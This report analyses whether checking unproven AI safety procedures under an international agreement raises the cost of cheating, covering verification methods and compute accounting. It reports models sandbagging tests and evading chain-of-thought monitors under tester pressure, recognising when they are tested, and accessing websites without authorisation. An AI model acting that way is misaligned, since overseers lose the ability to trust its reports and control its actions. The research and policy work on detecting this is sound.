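# Does checking unproven AI safety procedures make cheating on an agreement more costly?

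## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states make promises to each other about how the companies and laboratories under their authority build and release AI systems. Proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, because the worst dangers cross borders. A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon, or that escapes its operators' control, can do harm far from where its developer (the company or state laboratory) trained it.

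Some proposed agreements would restrict the scale of AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would impose the restrictions. Other agreements would let developers train large models, provided that they carry out the required safety training or testing steps. In this report, each of these required steps is called a procedure.

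Nobody has shown that existing AI safety procedures make a model safe. An unproven procedure is one that nobody has shown to reduce the danger that prompted it. To have such procedures checked, a state must spend money and let foreigners into its laboratories, even though the procedures may achieve nothing. One defence of checking them is that it makes cheating harder. A state that secretly breaks the agreement must hide what it is doing, and this takes resources whether or not the procedure ever made a model safer.

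### What a safety-procedure clause would contain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, gives an example of a testing rule. Every future frontier model would have to undergo specific tests of how much it increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to address it and pass further tests before deploying the model on a large scale.

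A working clause would need more detail than that. It would have to specify which models it covers, which steps the developer must take and with how much effort, which records the developer must keep, who may see them, and what counts as a breach. For example, for each model above a given size, a treaty might require two rounds of tests for dangerous capabilities, a fixed number of hours of red-teaming (in which people try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour), and a minimum amount of further training to make the model refuse dangerous requests. The developer would keep the test questions and the model's answers, the training data, the logs of the chips that did the work, and the names of the staff who signed it off. Whoever checks compliance (the verifier) could be another state, an international body or an auditor, and would have a right to inspect all of these records.

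### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have announced no clause of this kind, though testing before release is on their agenda. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Officials had already held a first session on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

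Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. None of the written statements released after the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details.

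A further round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Press coverage up to 1 December does not make clear whether that round took place or what it produced. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI on 1 December, mentions the Shenzhen summit and describes new disputes over chips and business rules, but does not mention an AI round.

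Two publications from outside government, both dated 24 November, came closer to the subject. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is the question a procedure clause would answer. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in the Safe AI Forum's *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. They cover approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

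Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thought any AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Exchanging best practices is much weaker than a treaty clause, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything or give either side the right to inspect the other.

### Checking that a step was done and checking that it worked

Procedural verification is checking whether a developer carried out a procedure as agreed. The procedure is a past event, so it leaves evidence that a verifier can examine. Suppose that the clause requires the developer to put 10,000 test questions to the model. The verifier can ask for all 10,000 answers, pick some at random, put the same questions to the same model and compare the results. Because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs, the verifier has to control the settings or allow some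 tolerance. The verifier must also be sure that the model being tested is the one the developer means to release. Baker and colleagues regard this identification of models, data and code as much the same problem whatever rule one wants to check. Despite these difficulties, the question of whether the developer carried out the procedure has a definite answer, and both sides can agree in advance what would settle it.

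To judge whether the procedure made the model safer, the verifier needs an agreed measure of danger, an estimate of how the model will behave in untested circumstances, and a comparison with how the same model would have behaved without the procedure.

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that a model gives dangerous help less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Those trials also have to resemble the attempts that real attackers will make, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Even if the trials showed that the model is safe, they wouldn't show that the safety procedure made it safe. Baker and colleagues write that a verifier might establish that a model scores below some limit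 on a risk test, but a separate analysis would still have to determine whether the limit addresses the worry behind it.

Procedural verification does not check whether a procedure works, so it cannot detect going through the motions, which means carrying out a procedure to the letter in a way that achieves nothing. For example, a developer can assign its red-teaming to inexperienced staff, have them repeat the same weak prompts for the required number of hours, and file a complete and truthful report, leaving no false record for a verifier to find.

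Even the narrower check is not yet dependable against a determined state. Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use external devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get round the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress, but that the methods relying on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

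### The argument in numbered premises

A cheat is a state or developer that breaks the agreement while claiming to keep it.

1. When a verifier checks a procedure, the procedure leaves records: test results, training logs, accounts of what the chips were doing, and the memories of the staff who did the work.
2. A cheat must therefore falsify those records, or do the real work elsewhere in a hidden pipeline (an undeclared second operation, with its own chips, staff and data, that trains or runs models outside the agreement), or silence insiders, the people who know of the breach through their work.
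3. Each of these adds to the cheat's concealment cost, meaning the money, time and lost performance that it bears to stay hidden, or to the detection probability, the chance that someone finds the breach and others believe it early enough to matter.
4. Some would-be cheats expect to gain less than the added cost and risk, and these will keep the agreement.

Checking a procedure can therefore deter some cheating even if the procedure does nothing for safety, because none of the four premises depends on the procedure working. This makes the argument attractive to anyone who doubts that developers will have proven procedures in time.

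The fourth premise has a simple form. A cheat who weighs expected gains against expected losses goes ahead when

G > C + p × L

where G is the gain from the breach, C the concealment cost, p the detection probability and L the loss that the cheat suffers once others find out. Verification works by raising C and p. If it lifts the right-hand side from 2 to 4, in whatever unit, it deters a cheat who expects to gain 3 and leaves undisturbed one who expects to gain 6. The argument thus promises least against the state that believes most strongly in the value of an AI lead. It also needs L to be more than nominal. When discovery brings a diplomatic protest and nothing else, raising p accomplishes little.

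The second premise is the most open to attack because its list of options is incomplete. It omits performing the required steps with little effort or skill. A developer that does this falsifies nothing, needs no second site and has no secret that a whistleblower (an insider who reports a breach) could prove with a document. An agreement can narrow this gap by specifying the effort and skill a step requires, but each specification must also be checked, and nobody knows which details of an unproven procedure matter.

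Another objection is that if the checks deter only the skipping of a useless step, they make other states no safer. The argument is stronger when the same records would also expose breaches that matter, such as an undeclared training run. Records of safety work help with this because they show which models the developer had and which chips it was using. They can feed into compute accounting, which means checking that the known work of a set of AI chips adds up to all the work they could have done. An opponent can fairly reply that the verifier could demand the chip records directly and leave the unproven procedure out of the treaty. A defender then has to name something the procedure contributes to detection that chip records alone would miss. The most likely candidate is the additional staff whom safety testing brings into contact with the model, since a cheat would have to deceive or trust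 each of them.

### Published versions of the parts

The premises above draw mostly on Baker and colleagues, who divide the checking of an AI agreement into two tasks. The first is to establish that declared uses of computing power are what the developer claims, which a developer could try to get around with false records. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, either on the spare capacity of known data centres or in hidden ones, which a developer could try to get around with a hidden pipeline. Each layer of verification, if fully built, could confirm compliance by itself, and several together would reinforce one another.

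The methods that rely on people apply to both tasks. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal a violation of any of the rules, so an engineer who helped could still expose a cheat who has got past the sensors. This comes close to the part of the second premise that deals with insiders. Baker and colleagues are cautious about how strong these methods are, because whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected.

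The four premises leave out one tactic, which is refusing inspection. A verifier who gets no access has seen no breach of the underlying rule. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal as a sign of such a breach, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or define it as a breach in its own right. That definition matters a good deal for unproven procedures, because a verifier whom a laboratory refuses access can establish a breach from the missing records alone, without proving that any model is dangerous or that the procedure would have made it less so. States would still have to agree on what to do next, and a state that valued its AI lead highly might choose to breach the agreement openly.

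Baker and colleagues consider only whether states follow the rules, and leave the choice of effective rules to other work. Applying their reasoning to procedures that may not be effective at all goes beyond their stated scope. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review when RAND released it. The deterrence calculation in the fourth premise is the standard one from the economics of law-breaking.

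### An invented example

Judging whether the added costs are large or trivial requires numbers, and there is no treaty yet from which to take them. The example below is invented, and its figures are round so that readers can replace them with their own.

One developer trains one frontier model a year under an agreement with a safety-procedure clause. About 300 of its staff know how to do the work. A hidden pipeline would need some of these people or others with the same skills, and any of them might notice that something was wrong. How likely they would be to speak up is a separate question.

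The developer keeps many records of its training and testing, such as the logs of individual test runs. To hide a breach, it would have to falsify 2% of them. The verifier draws 100 records at random, and the developer cannot know beforehand which ones. The example treats drawing a false record separately from recognising it as false.

Gains and losses are measured in months of AI progress, where one month is the improvement that the developer's best models would normally make in that time. If cheating gains a developer three months, its next model is as good as the one it would otherwise have had three months later. Diverting staff to forge logs, moving chips to a hidden site and being penalized after exposure all count as months lost. Money would be a poor measure because states are competing for the lead itself, and some would pay almost any sum for it. However, a loss of trust between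 governments, or the harm done by a dangerous model that nobody tested properly, is hard to convert into months.

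## Working out what a cheat gains by not following the procedure

How many months a cheat gains depends on what it does. A developer bound by the invented clause could commit four breaches:

- Skipping a step. The developer leaves out some of the required testing or safety training, and saves time and compute (computing power).
- Going through the motions. It saves the effort of skilled staff, and a weak test is unlikely to turn up anything inconvenient.
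- Hiding a result. The developer tests properly, gets a result that triggers a limit, such as a ban on release until it fixes the problem, and conceals the result. It gains the time that the limit would have cost.
- Hiding a model. The developer trains or runs a model that the verifier doesn't know about, and escapes every procedure and limit that would have applied to it.

Going through the motions belongs on the list because it defeats the purpose of the clause, even though the developer may be following its wording.

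### What safety work costs a developer

A developer that skips a step saves at most what it would have spent on that step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that safety received 6% of its AI research and development compute in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The share was 12% for the part of that research that AI drives. One week of the company's own measurements is weak evidence, and some of the safety work is probably research that no treaty would require.

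For comparison, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a developer that puts 5% of its total compute into safety research, 50% into capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and 45% into serving customers. In 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control.

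Gan's model can also be used to convert extra compute into months gained. It assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer that halves its research compute still works at about 71% of its former speed. If the developer moved its entire safety share into capability research, that research would grow from 50% to 55% of its compute and run √(55/50), or about 1.05, times as fast, which would gain the developer about 0.6 months over a year. Using Anthropic's 6% instead, and treating the other 94% as capability research, the gain is about 0.4 months. If research speed grew in proportion to compute, the two gains would be about 1.2 and 0.8 months. A treaty would probably require only part of what developers count as safety work, so a cheat that skipped a single step would gain less than these estimates.

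Testing also takes calendar time, and developers differ in how much they allow. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A clause that required six months of testing would make skipping it far more tempting than one that required a week. But the developer doesn't lose all of that time, because it can work on its next model while testers examine the last one. It loses more if nobody inside the company may use the model until testing ends, since developers use their own models for research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that OpenAI imposed such a rule on itself for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developer intends) before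 internal use.

A large developer would have little reason to cheat just to save the cost of an audit, which is small compared with its other spending. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic outside audit of a developer's safety practices might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one about $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A $1 million audit would come to about 0.01% of that.

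### What the limits cost

A developer can lose far more from a bad test result than from running the test. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' report on its filing for a stock-market listing. In the same filing, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new releases necessary to stay competitive. Under an agreement, a developer in OpenAI's position might be tempted to hide the result. If the agreement's limit would have held the model back for three months, hiding the result would gain the developer up to three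 months.

The gain from hiding a whole model depends on how strict the agreement is. If the agreement only requires procedures that take an honest developer two weeks a year, hiding a model saves those two weeks, and few states would build a hidden pipeline for that. If the agreement can stop the development of a class of models, the cheat gains as much time as the stop lasts.

| Breach | What the cheat avoids | Rough gain in the invented example |
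|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step | The compute and time the step would take | Under 1.2 months a year, plus any wait before internal use |
| Going through the motions | Skilled work, and the chance of a bad result | From almost nothing up to the length of the limit avoided |
| Hiding a result | The limit that the result would trigger | Three months, if the limit lasts three months |
| Hiding a model | Every procedure and limit | As long as the strictest limit lasts |

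Suppose checking the procedure sets a cheat back by one month on average. That would deter most developers from skipping a step, but not from hiding a result if doing so saved them three months. If the procedure does nothing for safety, the check has stopped only the breach that does the least harm.

### Whether deterring a harmless breach is worth anything

The main objection to the whole argument is that deterring such a breach makes nobody safer. If a procedure is useless, a model is as dangerous whether or not it went through the procedure, so a verifier who stops a developer from skipping it wastes money and political goodwill.

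One answer is that an unproven procedure may still work. Suppose experts give a procedure one chance in five of working, and that if it works it cuts the chance of a disaster by a tenth. On average it cuts that chance by 2%, and other states lose this reduction when a developer skips the procedure. For a large enough disaster, a 2% reduction could justify a good deal of inspection. But this answer gives up the most attractive feature of the original argument, which is that it was supposed to hold even if the procedure had no chance of working.

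Another answer is that secretly skipping the procedure harms the honest side by putting it behind. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that shows restraint alone can end up at a strategic disadvantage. If the procedure takes half a month a year, a state that secretly skips it gains that much time each year on a rival that follows it. The harm is real, but both states could remove it more easily by dropping the useless procedure.

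The most promising reply is that records of safety work may reveal a hidden result or a hidden model, both of which do matter. This reply holds only for some kinds of record.

### Which records constrain a developer's other conduct

Hiding a test result does harm only if the test reveals something about danger. Otherwise, it is as harmless as skipping a useless step. A test can reveal danger even if no one has shown that testing makes models safer. For instance, GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work, according to a person quoted by Windows Central. If the developer must keep every answer and the verifier can re-run the test, the developer can't simply leave out the bad answers.

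A developer could, however, test a different model from the one it releases. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data secret. The verifier could then confirm that the tested model has the same code and weights (the numbers that training produces) as the one in use. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work, this could catch a developer substituting a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

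This comparison is difficult even when developers are honest. OpenAI gives some outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards, according to its post on external testing. This helps testers see what a model could do without its protections, but the developer may have trained the model further since they tested it. A treaty verifier would need a record connecting the version tested to the version released.

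Hidden models are harder to catch by checking safety work, since the records help mainly by showing how much compute that work used. Suppose a developer's chips can do 100 units of work in a year, and it declares 50 units of capability research, 40 of customer service, 5 of safety testing and 5 of idle time. If the verifier re-runs a sample of the tests and confirms that they took 5 units, the developer can't have used that capacity to train something else. If the verifier can't tell how much work the tests needed, the developer could do 1 unit of testing, declare 5 and use the other 4 to train an undeclared model.

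A badly written safety clause can therefore help a cheat hide violations. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure compute but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. If a clause obliged developers to spend 20% of their compute on safety research, a verifier could hardly check how they used that compute. The final training run of a new model might fit inside the 20%, since final runs are a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. A clause requiring a fixed test that uses a known amount of compute would leave much less room to hide such a run.

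Many records don't constrain anything besides the procedure itself. A signed statement that red-teaming took place, a training certificate for staff or a truthful report on a declared model would look the same whether or not the developer had another model in a different data centre. Negotiators drafting a clause could ask whether a developer with a hidden model could hand over each record unchanged. If so, checking that record does nothing against hidden models and is useful only to the extent that the procedure itself works.

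Even routine tests might help in one way. By testing declared models regularly, the verifier learns how capable the developer's systems are at a given date. If the developer later shows abilities that its declared models lack, the verifier has a reason to ask where they came from. A careful cheat would avoid this by keeping its hidden model's work out of sight, but that would also reduce what it gains from the model.

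### Why going through the motions is so cheap

A developer that follows the procedure without making a real effort has to do almost nothing to hide this, because its records are accurate. An insider can say the work was poor, but the developer can reply that testing is difficult and its team did its best. Verifiers would struggle to tell a deliberately weak effort from an incompetent one.

The developer may not need accomplices either. A manager can avoid the limit without hiding a result by choosing an inexperienced team and a short deadline. If dangerous capabilities take two months to find, as they did with GPT-4, a one-week test will probably miss them, and the team can work honestly and still report that it found nothing.

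OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in 2024 shows how little a checklist might reveal. The company reportedly sent launch party invitations before the safety team had run its tests, and left the team little time to run them. "We basically failed at the process," Windows Central quotes a source as saying. Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI meant the tests to fail. But a verifier who asked only whether the tests took place would have found that they did.

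It is becoming easier to run a weak test by accident. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which leaves evaluators to guess how those models would behave in ordinary use. In a draft of its filing, Anthropic called this possibility a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express. A developer that suspects its model behaves well only under test can run the required test exactly as specified, file the good result and not disclose its suspicion.

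Several things limit what a developer gains by carrying out the procedure only for show. If the clause fixes the hours and the compute, the developer still has to use them, so most of its gain comes from the limits it avoids. The pretence doesn't help once someone inside has found the problem, because the developer then has a result to hide. Developers also often want to know about faults in their models for commercial reasons. OpenAI had good reason to find out that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes acted without users' permission, since customers would have noticed. Developers have less reason to look hard for dangers to outsiders, such as help with building weapons, and those are the dangers most likely to lead to an agreement.

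### Reading models' written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is called the chain of thought, and developers monitor it, usually with another AI model, for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. A treaty could easily require this monitoring, because it produces large, orderly logs.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI reported that the method was less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's more detailed safety document describes a "substantial decrease"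 in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI's report also gives reasons for caution about these findings, which came largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitors that raised those flags relied partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could be because that reasoning had become less revealing.

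The model's design may be part of the cause. According to a September report in Fortune (2026), Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which part of the reasoning never appears in words. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said that the earlier press report revealing this had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique.

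Suppose a treaty signed in 2025 had required developers to monitor written reasoning and keep the logs. In late 2026, a developer that complied fully would still have produced the same kinds of logs, and a verifier would still have found full compliance, even though the protection had weakened. A developer that wanted to comply in form only could have chosen a design that puts less of the reasoning into words, without falsifying anything.

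The logs have also lost value as evidence of hidden results, because a model that leaves incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning gives the developer fewer bad findings to hide. They would keep most of their value for compute accounting. Each log corresponds to work that an identified model did on the developer's chips, and a verifier could re-run a sample to check it, even if the reasoning leaves things out. This gives a state some reason to keep monitoring in an agreement after it has stopped trusting monitoring as a safety measure. However, monitoring would use a lot of compute for this purpose. OpenAI says that it now monitors all of Astra's external work that involves using software tools, "with significant compute cost", but doesn't give a figure.

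### How developers have treated their own commitments

Developers' existing safety commitments give some idea of which breaches to expect, since until recently nobody could force a company to keep them. There were many lapses in 2025 and 2026, most of them in public.

Some developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Kaplan also argued that the change renewed the company's commitment to safety, because one company pausing while its rivals race on doesn't make the world safer. Future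 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel described this as "moving the goalposts".

Others left themselves a way out from the start. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Such a clause lets a developer release a risky model because a rival has already released a similar one, without breaking its framework or lying. The frameworks are also weak by the standards of the industry's own best practice. Stelling (2025) calculated in *Evaluating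 AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median.

OpenAI's disputes with the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, concern what OpenAI's published rules require. Since the start of 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, though each company writes its own. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to act alone for long periods. It said it believed this model lacked that ability. Fortune also reported that Nathan Calvin, general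 counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that the Midas Project argued OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the ability.

In September the Midas Project made a further accusation against OpenAI. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in a risk tier for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company then published no tiers for its next three major releases. OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation,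 a tiny fraction of what a large developer spends on compute.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to at least one Australian government website in June 2026. The company told Australia only in September, by emailing a public mailbox. It later apologised and said that its models had accessed four such sites and that it should have handled its response better, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

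### Whether unchecked developers falsify

In these cases the developers rewrote promises, interpreted them narrowly, left out assessments or reported late. None of the critics accused a developer of inventing a test result. Developers have also published unwelcome findings, as OpenAI did about Astra's reasoning. On this record, a developer that nobody inspects has little reason to forge anything, since it can change its policy and explain why.

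The record is weak evidence that developers would never falsify results, because it includes only lapses that outsiders learned about, and a successful forgery would be missing from it. The companies also mostly chose how to respond to their own findings, as OpenAI did when GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. A company that expected an automatic ban might be less willing to publish such a result. States also have more reason than companies to conceal violations, and resources for doing so that companies lack.

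Under a treaty, no single developer could rewrite the requirements, which is the easiest way to avoid them. Checking would then make it risky to skip a step and claim to have done it. The lapses so far suggest that most companies that still wanted to avoid the procedure would do the required work badly, since that is closest to what they already do and doesn't require lying. States that expected a hidden result or model to give them months of advantage would have more reason to go to the trouble of hiding it.

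## Pricing falsified records

A party that hides a test result or a model has to make its records agree with a false account of what it did. The effort this takes depends on the kind of record. Forging a signature can take a minute, but a false account of a training run has to match the results when a verifier repeats part of the computation.

### Which records a cheat can invent afterwards

A record is hard to invent if it must agree with something the cheat doesn't control. The table lists the main kinds of record, starting with the easiest to invent.

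| Record | What a false one would have to agree with |
|---|---|
| Sign-offs | Other paperwork, and the memory of whoever supposedly signed |
| Staff messages | Other messages, and the dates of events that outsiders know about |
| Test transcripts | The answers the model gives when the verifier repeats the questions |
| Compute logs | The electricity the chips used, and the work the declared runs needed |
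| Data lists | The model itself, which predicts text it trained on better than other text |
| Saved model versions | Each other, because each version follows from the one before by fixed arithmetic |

A developer that is cheating can forge sign-offs and messages after the verifier asks for them. The forgeries have to match other evidence, but nearly all of it is on the developer's own computers, where the developer can change it too. The exceptions are any copies that outsiders hold, such as a contractor who did some of the testing, and the memories of staff, who might report the forgery.

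A test transcript is as easy to write as a message, and a verifier who can't ask the same model the same questions has only the text as evidence.

Compute logs list which chips ran which jobs and for how long. Baker and colleagues propose checking them against electricity meters on the servers, which show how many hours the chips were active. But a chip may do anything from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical maximum work, depending on the job and the software, so a cheat could overstate how many chip-hours a declared job needed. They suggest that the verifier could assume declared work ran efficiently and ask the developer to explain any remaining chip-hours. They recognise that honest developers with inefficient software might then be unable to account for all their chip-hours.

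Saved model versions are the hardest records to invent. Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights during large training runs, and each copy holds millions or billions of numbers that a forger can't choose freely.

### How commitments and re-running work

Falsifying a record is harder if the developer had to commit to its contents before knowing what the verifier would check. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces an entirely different string, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. The developer can send the verifier this string on the day it makes a record, which is called making a cryptographic commitment. When the developer later hands over the file, the verifier can recompute the string and see whether the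 file has changed.

A commitment shows only that the record is the original. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that sealing a record prevents later edits but doesn't make it true. A developer can still commit to a record that was false when written, but it can no longer adapt its story to the verifier's questions.

Partial re-running tests whether the training records are true. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each using a batch of data. Suppose a run takes 100,000 steps and the developer saves the weights every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 100 segments. The developer commits to the saved versions, the code and the order of the data. The verifier then picks three segments at random, re-runs each from its saved starting weights on the listed data, and compares the result with the next saved version. This takes about 3% of the original run's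 compute.

Now suppose the run was safety training and the developer skipped it. The developer has no saved versions that lead into one another, and the obvious way to get some is to do the training. To cheat, the developer must now find numbers that pass a calculation, rather than just write convincing paperwork. If there is no shortcut, forging the step takes as much work as carrying it out.

There may be a shortcut to falsifying records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a system for monitoring large training runs, warned that a developer might construct a false set of records that leads to exactly the same model as the real set. Much of the research since has tried to rule this out.

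### Proof of training data and what followed

In an early proposal, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the developer hashes its training records and the verifier later chooses which batches to check.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a more demanding goal in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Under what they called Proof-of-Training-Data, a developer should be able to convince a verifier of which data produced a given model. Re-running all the training would settle the matter, but a government would need as much compute as all the developers it audited combined. The three researchers assumed that a developer lies only if it expects to get away with it. They looked for tests that take little compute and can be applied to the whole run, so that the verifier re-runs only a few segments.

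Their method derives the model's starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the data. A developer that alters one item in the list gets a completely different order, so it can't easily build a false list around a finished model. The method also uses memorisation. A model that has just trained on a piece of text predicts it better than comparable text it hasn't seen, and this effect gradually fades. A verifier can therefore use the saved versions of the model to tell whether it trained on the listed data at about the time the developer claims.

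Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. The tests exposed a record that joined two separate runs and another that contained artificial versions of the model calculated from two real ones. They could also detect when a developer had trained on less data than it claimed. The memorisation test missed undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for, but re-running the affected segment revealed it. The new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-running.

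The method would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and very small changes to the weights. Either might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because nobody knows the training data in advance. That is a serious gap for a clause on safety procedures, since developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

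Another difficulty is that re-running usually gives only an approximate match. Computers round numbers, so adding the same list in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips differ in the order they use. The verifier has to accept results that are close enough, which leaves some room for cheating. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, removed this tolerance by making different kinds of chip calculate in the same order. Anyone can re-run any training step of their 1.6-billion-weight model and get exactly the same numbers. But training took about five times as long as with standard optimised software, and few states competing for a lead would accept that slowdown for their main training runs.

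*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes an approach with much lower overhead. A program on the developer's machines writes a signed chain of records during training and re-runs occasional steps at random. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long as usual, but the verifier has to trust that the developer can't copy or alter the program without leaving a trace. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help researchers trust each other's published results. The assumption may be reasonable there, but a state that owns the machines and has an intelligence service is a much stronger opponent.

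All of these methods have a problem with secrecy. Choi and colleagues' method, for example, gives the verifier the developer's data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), this is partly because the proof must also cover the intermediate quantities that training produces and the random choice of data.

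*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 882 seconds to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving all 80,957 steps of Donaghy and colleagues' run would take more than two years, even if they were no harder to prove than the small network's. *zkLLMPoT* describes a far faster method, but it certifies the outcome of training instead of the individual steps, so it is little use to a verifier who wants to know whether the developer carried out a required step.

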